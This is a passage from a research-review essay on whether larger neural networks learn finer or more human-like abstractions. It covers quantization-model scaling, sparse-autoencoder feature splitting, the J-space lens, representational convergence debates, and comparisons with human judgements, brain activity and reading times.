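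They also found that merging the labels of an image task into broader classes left the exponents unchanged, while using different images or adding noise changed them considerably. In those experiments, the rate of refinement depended on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. This supports the case for natural abstractions, though sorting the same images into fewer classes is still a fairly similar goal.

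### Skills in order of usefulness

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives the same smooth curve from a very different process. The paper assumes that a network learns indivisible skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. Networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the k-th quantum helps with a share of the text proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

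If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times the parameters has ten times the quanta. Its reducible loss comes from the quanta it lacks. Adding up the frequencies of those missing quanta gives a loss proportional to n^(−α) for a model with n quanta, so the loss also falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters.

With α = 0.1, ten times the parameters cut the reducible loss by 21%, exactly as on the 40-dimensional surface. We therefore can't tell from a loss curve whether the larger model has ten times as many skills, as here, or cells that are 6% narrower, as on the surface.

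A model can learn a very large number of quanta before running out. At α = 0.1, the thousandth quantum is useful about 2,000 times less often than the first, and a model that had learned the first million would still have about 24% of the original reducible loss. Data can become the limit before parameters do. If learning each quantum requires some minimum number of examples, learning ten times as many quanta takes about 12.6 times as much data, because the rarer ones turn up less often.

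In this model, all learners of the same text share one ordered list. A larger learner keeps the items a smaller one has and adds new ones in steps. This fits Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions form a discrete set. But the list has no end, so refinement never stops, as in the sloping world.

Michaud and colleagues first checked the mechanism on artificial data. Each input contained 500 switches, only one of them on, followed by 100 bits. The active switch selected three of those bits, and the network had to predict whether an odd number of them were ones. Some switches were on far more often than others. As the networks grew, they learned the subtasks for individual switches abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

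Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens of real text as the Pythia language models grew from 19 million parameters to 6.4 billion. The results were less tidy here, because the loss dropped at one size on some tokens but improved at several sizes on most. Those tokens may depend on several quanta, though the researchers concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They add that even the sudden drops could be noise, since they did not have several training runs for each size. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which changes to the smallest model's parameters would improve its prediction of each one. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24. The predicted exponent was −1.08, and the difference is within the uncertainty, which was at least 0.2.

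### Newer tests of both accounts

A sudden improvement in performance can hide gradual learning. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks slowly built internal features that did not yet improve their answers, then suddenly mastered the whole task. Someone looking only at the answers would have counted one quantum. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

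A power law in the loss doesn't establish that the skills behind it have power-law frequencies. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained language-model networks to predict random walks on a graph, and found scaling laws even when the correlations in the data did not follow a power law. They also trained networks on text from a series of simplified language models, and the scaling exponent changed steadily as the text became simpler.

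In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the exponent itself for models limited by data. Their formula uses how quickly the correlation between two tokens in the text fades as they get further apart, and how much the uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding context gets longer. It has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the results for two types of network on two collections of text.

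A rough argument links these measurements to how much a model improves with more data. As with the magnet, a correlation of ρ takes about 1/ρ² examples to detect, so more data lets a model detect the weaker correlations between more distant words. The second measurement then shows how much the longer context helps. On this account, how far a learner gets depends on how much data it has, and the text determines how quickly it improves as data is added.

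In practice, data may be the first resource to run out. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantization model to repeated training on the same text. Repetition adds no new examples of rare skills, so parameters and unique data jointly limit how many skills a model can learn. None of these studies found a point at which there was no more structure in language to learn, although their models were small by 2026 standards. This is compatible with the natural abstraction view if the further structure adds to a stable core. Loss curves can't show whether it does, so researchers have to look inside the models.

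### A dictionary for internal activity

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a simple version from OpenAI:

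1. An encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a score for the current activations.
2. The tool keeps the k highest scores, perhaps 32 of them, and sets the others to zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each surviving score by that feature's own list of numbers and adds up the results.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the total as close as possible to the original activations. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature scores highly to try to work out what it represents. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), people sorted 100 features that had already passed a basic filter. They judged that 42 responded to an idea expressed in different words, 31 to one word or its close relatives, 8 to a role in the text such as comparison, and 19 to things like punctuation, fragments or noise.

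The dictionary's capacity is separate from the language model's. Specifying which 32 of 32,768 features are active takes about 362 bits, not counting how strong each one is. Each doubling of the dictionary adds about 32 bits, one for each active feature. A larger dictionary can therefore describe the same activations in more detail without any change to the model.

Gao and colleagues built a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Even a dictionary of that size left out a good deal that GPT-4 was using.

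### Splitting and new arrivals

Anthropic researchers noticed in 2023 that a feature in a small dictionary often corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, a pattern called feature splitting. One of their features responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary it became three features, for letters, digits and encoded text. In 2024, a larger dictionary for the model Claude 3 Sonnet had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

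The researchers enlarged only the dictionary and kept the language model the same, so these results don't show that greater capacity makes a model's abstractions finer. A larger dictionary can reveal more detail in the same model, as a stronger microscope does in the same cell.

Splitting bears on whether the model has one natural list of features for a dictionary to find. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, each twice as large as the last, and added two for Google's Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the errors for the GPT-2 dictionaries, each of which used between 35 and 44 features at a time on average.

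| Features in the dictionary | Average squared error | Reduction from the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 6% |

The gains shrink, but there is no size at which the dictionary seems to be finished.

To find out what the extra features in a larger dictionary did, Leask and colleagues moved them into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. A feature adds new information if it lowers the smaller dictionary's error. If the error rises, the feature duplicates what the smaller dictionary already has, and the researchers can swap it with its counterparts there rather than add it. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by how closely their directions matched. For GPT-2, they counted a feature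 as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, where 1 means identical.

By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second dictionary were new compared with the first. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and none of the 768 features in the first dictionary corresponded to it. So the smaller dictionary had missed some things entirely, and doubling its size added many new features as well as splitting old ones.

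Some features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in the smaller ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. Training rewards descriptions with few active features, so it may produce a "blue square" feature in the larger dictionary even though that feature contains nothing beyond "blue" and "square".

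Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second, smaller dictionary on the features of the first. They described each of the first dictionary's 49,152 features as a combination of about four parts, drawn from a set of 2,304. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Given descriptions of a feature's parts, another language model picked the right feature from five choices 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

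The parts explained only 55% of the variation among the features, and GPT-2 may not build "Einstein" from those parts even though it can be divided into them. The experiment is strong evidence that a dictionary's size and training affect which units it finds, but much weaker evidence that the model has no natural units. Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### Broad features with holes in them

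A larger dictionary can also leave gaps in a broad feature without replacing it. For example, a dictionary might have a feature for words that begin with S, and a larger one might also have a feature for "snake". The "snake" feature can include the information that the word begins with S, so the larger dictionary can use one fewer active feature by leaving the broad one inactive whenever "snake" appears. Researchers call this feature absorption. Anyone relying on the label "begins with S" would find unexplained exceptions.

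*SAEBench* (2025) compared several kinds of sparse autoencoder with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better and scored higher on automated tests of interpretability, but absorption got worse, though only slightly in Matryoshka, or nested, dictionaries. During training, the first few features of a Matryoshka dictionary must reconstruct the activations as well as they can alone, as must a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Broad features have to remain accurate because the smallest group depends on them.

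In the gear example, an ordinary dictionary may go from three sectors to four and lose the old boundaries. Training strongly favors a nested dictionary going from three to six, which keeps the old boundaries. But people designed nested dictionaries to do this, so the survival of their broad features is no evidence that a language model keeps its own old concepts as it grows.

The narrower features don't seem harder to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), features from dictionaries of different sizes were about equally easy to explain. However, the automated scores may be too high for large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored well, even though the feature doesn't respond to many other uses of the word. They warn that this problem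 gets worse as features become more specific.

### One quantity, many entries

Some of the things a network represents vary continuously. If a model represented the gear's angle, its activations might lie on a circle, and no single feature could capture all of it. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows how a dictionary can keep lowering its error by adding features that each cover a small part of such a shape. This may leave fewer features for rarer concepts.

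Suppose the dictionary can use only one feature at a time and places its features evenly around the circle. The average squared error is about 5% of the squared radius with 8 features and about 1.3% with 16. Each doubling cuts the error to roughly a quarter, and the dictionary appears to find more concepts. But the network still tracks only one quantity, which the larger dictionary records more precisely. The number of features in a dictionary is therefore a poor guide to how many quantities a model tracks.

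*The Geometric Wall* (2026) used 150 artificial surfaces to test how shape affects dictionaries. The number of dimensions determined how quickly dictionaries improved as they grew, and the curvature determined how much error remained at the largest size. In six layers of a Gemma model, the error floors, estimated from dictionaries of many sizes, followed the same order as the layers' curvature. Dictionaries thus seem to obey their own resolution-limited law, which is another reason not to mistake their growth for growth in the model.

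### A larger model under the same dictionary

The relevant comparison for the two views keeps the tool fixed and enlarges the model. Gao and colleagues came close to this with a series of models that shared GPT-4's design and training method but differed in size, allowing 32 active features in every case. A dictionary of a given size described the larger models less accurately, so they needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Enlarging the dictionary also reduced the error more slowly for the larger models.

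This is what we would expect if larger models track more quantities, and it is the most direct evidence here that the models themselves become finer. But there are several other possible explanations. Larger models usually have longer lists of activations, so 32 features have more numbers to reproduce. A larger model might use the same concepts but have more of them active at once, or it might represent continuous quantities more precisely. It might also have more unstructured variation, which Gao and colleagues mention as a possible reason even very large dictionaries leave some error. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which features the larger model added and whether it still had the smaller model's features.

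Comparisons between published models are harder still to interpret. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) looked for features with one dominant role in the mechanism that gives a model access to information from earlier words. A smaller share of features qualified in Llama-3.1-8B than in the Gemma 2 models. But the Llama dictionary had 32,768 features, compared with 16,384 for Gemma-2-9B. The larger dictionary may have split a single role among several narrower features, so dictionary size may explain part of the difference.

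### What a model can put into words

A different method starts from the model's vocabulary instead of a learned dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction of internal activity that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They call these directions the Jacobian lens. The J-space is the part of the activity that a few of these directions can account for.

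About 25 of these directions were typically active at once in the middle layers. Together they never explained more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. The researchers also extracted the model's full representations of various concepts, and the median share of a representation that lay in the J-space was 6 to 7%. Most features from sparse autoencoders also lay outside the J-space, and these tended to concern grammar and other routine processing.

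This small part strongly affects what the model reports about its own thoughts. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They replaced its choice with another item in the internal activity at every token. The new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they changed only the J-space part of the representation, and in 5% when they changed only the rest, by the same amount.

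Suppressing the J-space also destroyed the model's ability to answer questions that require several silent steps of reasoning, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts. The share of variation is therefore a bad measure of importance, though it is a better measure of how much activity the lens leaves unexplained.

The J-space also holds only a few unrelated things at a time. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held about six of the words read so far at any point. When the words came from one category, such as animals, it held nearly all 80 words on the list after the model had read just a few. Gurnee and colleagues think the model was representing the shared category through its members.

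A very large model thus appears to pass its deliberate reasoning through a narrow channel. Wentworth and Lorell expected natural latents to appear where a predictor has limited bandwidth between its parts, so this channel would be a good place to look for them. It would be useful to test whether the channel widens in larger models, and whether it carries the same things in models trained differently.

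People can easily read the contents of the J-space because the method searches only for directions that correspond to single tokens. An abstraction without a one-token name could therefore guide the model's reasoning without appearing in the basic version of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in some middle layers, the model amplified certain sparse-autoencoder features even more strongly than the lens's own directions. They take this as evidence that those features may be closer than the lens's directions to the concepts the model uses.

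## Whether larger models come to resemble people or drift away

Dictionaries and lenses describe one model at a time. To find out whether models become more like people as they grow, researchers have to compare two sets of representations. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it produces for that input. Researchers usually check whether the same inputs are similar in both sets. They can't match the numbers one by one, because two networks may produce lists of different lengths and a person produces no list.

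### Comparing similarities

Suppose a person and an image model each see pictures of a lizard, a dog, a leaf and a flower, and each rank the six possible pairs from most alike (1) to least alike (6). The model relies heavily on colour and texture, so it ranks the green lizard and the leaf among the most alike pairs.

| Pair | Person's ranking | Model's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf and flower | 1 | 2 |
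| Lizard and dog | 2 | 5 |
| Lizard and leaf | 3 | 1 |
| Dog and flower | 4 | 4 |
| Lizard and flower | 5 | 3 |
| Dog and leaf | 6 | 6 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the correlation between the two rankings, which is 0.49 here. Identical rankings would score 1, and unrelated ones would average 0.

A nearest-neighbour score is the share of pictures for which the person and the model place the same other picture closest. They agree only about the flower, so they score 1 out of 4. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least. These four pictures form four possible sets of three, and the person and the model would agree on only one set. Guessing would be right a third of the time on either test, so the same model looks moderately human by one measure and worse than guessing by these two.

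Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also uses every pair, but it compares the similarities themselves instead of their ranks, so the largest differences dominate the score. To compare a model with a brain, researchers can record how neurons respond to a set of images, fit a weighted sum of the model's activity to those responses, and test the fit on new images. McGrath and colleagues used the same kind of linear fit to look for human concepts in AlphaZero.

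### The case for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons to expect more convergence as models grow:

- **More tasks:** every extra task rules out some representations, so a model that does many things well has fewer to choose from.
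- **More capacity:** if a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to reach it.
- **Simplicity:** a large network could fit its data in many ways, but training favours simple ones, and Huh and colleagues think this bias grows with size.

The capacity argument assumes that one representation is best for every learner, which is the point in dispute between the two views of abstraction.

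They also prove convergence for an idealised world. A learner sees pairs of observations and has to tell whether they occurred close together in time. At its best, the similarity it gives to observations a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

If lightning and thunder occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity, measured as pointwise mutual information, is 3 bits. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, the pictures occur together as often as the captions do, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only captions learn the same similarities between events.

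Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and no picture conveys a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't cover such cases. They suggest that the amount of information captions and pictures share would then limit the agreement.

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks were more alike. They also gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each picture and its caption, they counted how many of the ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

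Even complete convergence between models would not make them human-like, since they could all move away from human concepts together.

### Chance agreement grows with model size

Larger models can score higher without being any more alike. If two unrelated representations have p₁ and p₂ effective dimensions and researchers compare them on n inputs, their average CKA is

√(p₁ × p₂) / (n − 1),

a formula given by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*. With 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.10 if both have 100 dimensions and about 0.39 if both have 400. Wider networks usually have more dimensions, so their scores rise by chance alone. The chance level for nearest neighbours depends only on the number of neighbours and inputs.

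Depth can also inflate measured similarity, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) correct for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and repeating the whole calculation each time, including the search for the best layers. They set the new zero at the score that only about one shuffle in twenty exceeds, and rescale so that perfect agreement still scores 1. For example, if that score is 0.40, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 0.17.

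Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between nearest-neighbour similarity and language ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they represent as neighbours, but not in the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

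Shi and colleagues reply that the correction may itself have removed the trend in CKA. The threshold depends on the layers with the most effective dimensions, and in some families of models it rises faster with size than the raw score does. For the first LLaMA models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

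Their own results also show that these trends are fragile. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values before comparing models. With clipping, the correlation between the size of the BLOOMZ language models and their middle layers' agreement with vision models was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest neighbours. Without it, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. This reversal makes the trend weak evidence about what the models have learned.

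Shared design may also explain some of the agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports an average CKA of 0.864 for untrained networks and 0.612 for trained ones. Training therefore made these models less alike overall. The remaining similarity could be left over from the design, or training could have replaced one source of similarity with another. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises the possibility that some of the reported convergence is spurious correlation.

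### Millions of pictures instead of a thousand

Two models may have the same nearest neighbour for a picture because a set of only 1,024 pictures contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 15 million, and the share of the ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

Both models found better neighbours in the larger set, but in different ways. For a captioned picture of a car, a vision model may find another car in the same pose, while a language model may find a caption about the same make. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared 35 to 62% of their neighbours in the larger sets. Agreement between a vision model and a language model also held when the neighbourhood was always the nearest 1% of items, which is 150,000 neighbours in a set of 15 million.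 Koepke and colleagues conclude that pictures and text lead to the same broad categories but different finer distinctions.

Shi and colleagues object that ten neighbours cover a smaller region when the set is larger, so part of the drop is a change of scale. Koepke and colleagues largely agree, since they enlarged the set to test finer distinctions. They disagree with Huh's group about whether a shared coarse structure counts as convergence.

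In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues increased the number of pictures from 256 to 16,384. Each doubling reduced the typical overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's by about 33%, whereas overlap due to chance alone would fall by 50%. The reduction was about 14% for two vision models and less than 1% for two copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. So models that have more in common agree on finer distinctions.

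Agreement on coarse categories supports Wentworth's claim that capable learners need not share senses to form the same abstractions, since text and pixels are very different inputs. Finer distinctions would support it only if more capable models turned out to agree on them, and Koepke and colleagues found no sign of that. In a set of a million pictures, better language models shared no more of their ten nearest neighbours with a vision model than weaker ones did.

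They also examined the main directions of variation in each model's activity. The RSA score between vision and language was 0.75 when they kept only the top three directions, and it fell to 0.55 as they restored the rest. The smaller directions contain more than noise, because they are similar across models of the same kind. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not fully explain the mismatch.

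Vision and language models agreed 77 to 85% as well as two vision models did within a single category of picture, but 51 to 58% as well on the ordering of all pairs together. The worst disagreement is therefore not about small differences within a category, so not all of the results fit a simple division between coarse and fine.

Newer models have also departed from the original trend. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that agreement with vision models levelled off among those that did best on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by word prediction and common sense. The evidence is consistent with a stable coarse core to which different learners add different details, but it gives little indication of whether people use the same core.

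### Which picture is the odd one out?

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared vision models with people using 1.46 million judgements that an earlier study had collected from 5,301 participants. For each judgement, a participant picked the odd one out of three pictures, and the pictures covered 1,854 kinds of object. People disagree about many of these triplets, so even a perfect predictor would be right only 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

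How often a model agreed with people had almost no correlation with its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition (0.099), or with its number of parameters. The training objective mattered much more, since networks with the same design but different objectives differed substantially. Models trained on captioned pictures, or on very large and varied collections, matched people best.

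The larger models recognised objects better, but their similarity judgments were no closer to human ones and no further from them. These results don't fit the view that larger models replace their concepts or the view that they add finer ones. Training objectives and data explain most of the differences between models.

Much of the human structure was also present in the models but had the wrong weight. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation, which stretches some directions in a model's activity and shrinks others, to bring it closer to people's judgments. The best models then agreed with people 60 to 61.5% of the time on pictures of objects not used in the fit. Two learners can hold similar information but give different weights to the same differences. The effect of the transformation resembles the change in the spectrum when a learner gives errors in one component more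 weight.

More data may not close the remaining gap between models and people. The models trained on captioned pictures matched people about equally well, whether they were trained on 400 million images or 6.6 billion. Food and animals were easier to find in the models' activity than sports equipment and royal objects.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, then asked people about three kinds of image triplet. Coarse triplets show things from broadly different categories, fine triplets show things from the same category, and class-boundary triplets show two things from one category and a third from another. They also adjusted the models to imitate human judgements, using a "teacher" model they had fitted to the earlier data.

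| Kind of triplet | Original models | Adjusted models | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–57.7%, and 62.9% for one model | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 82.0–93.7% for classifiers and models trained on captioned pictures, 70.4% for a captioning model | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The adjusted models can exceed the agreement among people because the researchers compared them with the majority's answer, which individuals often don't give.

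The original models were good at telling categories apart but poor at judging how broad categories relate. One classifier did barely better than chance on coarse triplets. It placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours or textures, much like the model in the worked example. Scale had not solved the problem by 2025, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models.

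This seems to conflict with the finding that vision and language models share coarse structure. That may be partly because Koepke and colleagues worked mainly with DINOv2, the best of the original models on coarse triplets. People also agree less about coarse triplets than about the others, probably because the answer depends on which abstract property they consider most important. Given a dog, a fish and a boat, one person may group the animals and another the things found in water.

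The adjustment also improved the models' performance on other tasks. Given one labelled example of each category, the adjusted models did better in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of photographs that models often get wrong, accuracy rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points. If human categories were arbitrary, imitating them should not have helped so widely. But people also chose the categories in most of these tests, so the improvement is only moderate evidence that the categories come from the world.

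### Likeness learned from people

Data made by people can also make a model more human-like than its environment alone would. People write about the differences they notice and name the categories they use, so a model that learns to predict their words will learn those categories too. This could explain why models trained on captioned pictures match human judgements better. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) report in *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models* that even large language models align with activity in the brain's higher visual areas. The text these models are trained on reflects what its writers saw and thought worth mentioning.

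Human vision and human choices also shape photographs. Huh and colleagues found that colours arranged by how often they occur together in pictures form roughly the same layout as colours arranged by human perception. A model trained on text gave a similar layout. The result from pictures seems independent of language, but cameras usually record red, green and blue because human eyes respond to roughly those ranges, and people choose what to photograph. Huh and colleagues also note that AI researchers often aim for human-like systems and may discard designs that would have produced other kinds of intelligence.

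AlphaZero's concepts are better evidence on this point because it learned without human games. An equivalent test in vision would be to train models on recordings of scenes that nobody chose or labeled, made with sensors unlike human eyes, and then compare how closely the larger and smaller ones resemble people.

### Brains and behaviour

If models converge on a representation of reality that brains share, larger models should match brain activity better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes this prediction and also predicts that models trained on more kinds of task should match better.

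*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) is the most systematic test in vision. It trained over 600 models under controlled conditions, varying the number of parameters and the amount of data, and compared them with primates' behaviour on recognition tasks and with neural activity in several areas along the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. As the models grew, their behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates, but their match to neural activity improved at first and then levelled off.

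This is consistent with models adding finer concepts that help with recognition but don't correspond to what the neurons represent. The recordings may also be too limited to reveal further improvement. In either case, a model can give answers similar to people's without representing things the same way.

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) finds that networks optimised for performance are becoming worse models of the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the recognition pathway. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) warns of the same problem in biology generally.

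If models were replacing human-like features with others, one would expect a decline. But besides enlarging a network, developers raise its accuracy by changing its design, training images and objective, any of which could lead it to use different features. The controlled study found a plateau, so size alone probably doesn't cause the decline.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found a possible reason for the plateau. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions of activity from networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that many networks shared were the ones that best matched human brain scans. Keeping fewer than ten of each network's most widely shared dimensions, and dropping the rest, had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

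This is some of the best evidence for a small common core, and it agrees with the comparison of vision with language, which peaked at three directions. A larger model could add many dimensions outside the core without looking more or less like a brain. But the scans were functional magnetic resonance images, which average the activity of many neurons, so they may miss finer dimensions that brains and networks also share.

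The choice of layer can affect such comparisons too. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that models of various sizes could match human behaviour well. The layer that matched best was always the last one in convolutional networks, an older design, but was in the middle of newer networks trained on captioned pictures. Comparing only final layers would make the newer networks look less human than they are.

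### Models that read too well

Language models allow a test that involves no similarity judgements. People slow down at words they don't expect, and a model's surprisal measures how unexpected a word is to the model:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words).

A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits. Researchers measure how much a model's surprisal improves their predictions of how long people spend on each word.

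Studies of smaller models had consistently found that the better a model predicted text, the better it predicted human reading times. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) discusses the opposite pattern among larger models, which predict text better but reading times less well.

Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, tested models that varied in both size and amount of training data to separate the two effects. For most models of the sizes now in common use, surprisal (a measure of how improbable the model rates each word) predicted human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and less well after that. Oh concludes that the amount of training data mainly explains the poorer fit, though a model also needs a minimum capacity to match people at all.

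Two billion tokens is roughly 1.5 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 11 years to get through them. A model trained on much more text may easily predict a rare name or technical phrase that makes a human reader pause.

The fit also improves when models share a limit with people. Earlier work on English and Japanese found that models biased towards recent words predicted reading times better, while other models usually underestimated them. This supports the argument in *Abstractions are not Natural* that learners resemble one another partly because they have similar constraints.

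These results don't show that larger models have replaced human concepts. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, and two readers can understand "enzyme" in the same way even if only one of them expected it. The models' expectations also became less human mainly because of more data, rather than greater capacity.

### Whether people can understand the parts

A model could resemble people by all these measures and still be hard to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested interpretability in a large experiment with human participants, covering nine vision networks and the two most common methods for explaining what their units respond to. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand, and the latest networks seemed harder to understand than older ones.

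This result counts against the rise in Olah's curve, which was based on a comparison of two image classifiers. But nine networks are still a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The experiment also tested units, which need not correspond to concepts. If a newer network spreads each concept over many units, its units become harder to interpret even if its concepts are as familiar as before. The result could therefore come from a change in how networks store concepts, not in which concepts they have.

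The interpretability scores for language models in the last section came from dictionaries of different sizes, so they don't show how interpretability changes with model size. In a comparable experiment, researchers would take features from small and large models in the same family and ask people to predict which new texts would activate each one. The dictionaries would have to describe each model equally well, so larger models would need larger dictionaries. Larger dictionaries also cause feature splitting, so the researchers would need to test several dictionary sizes on each model.
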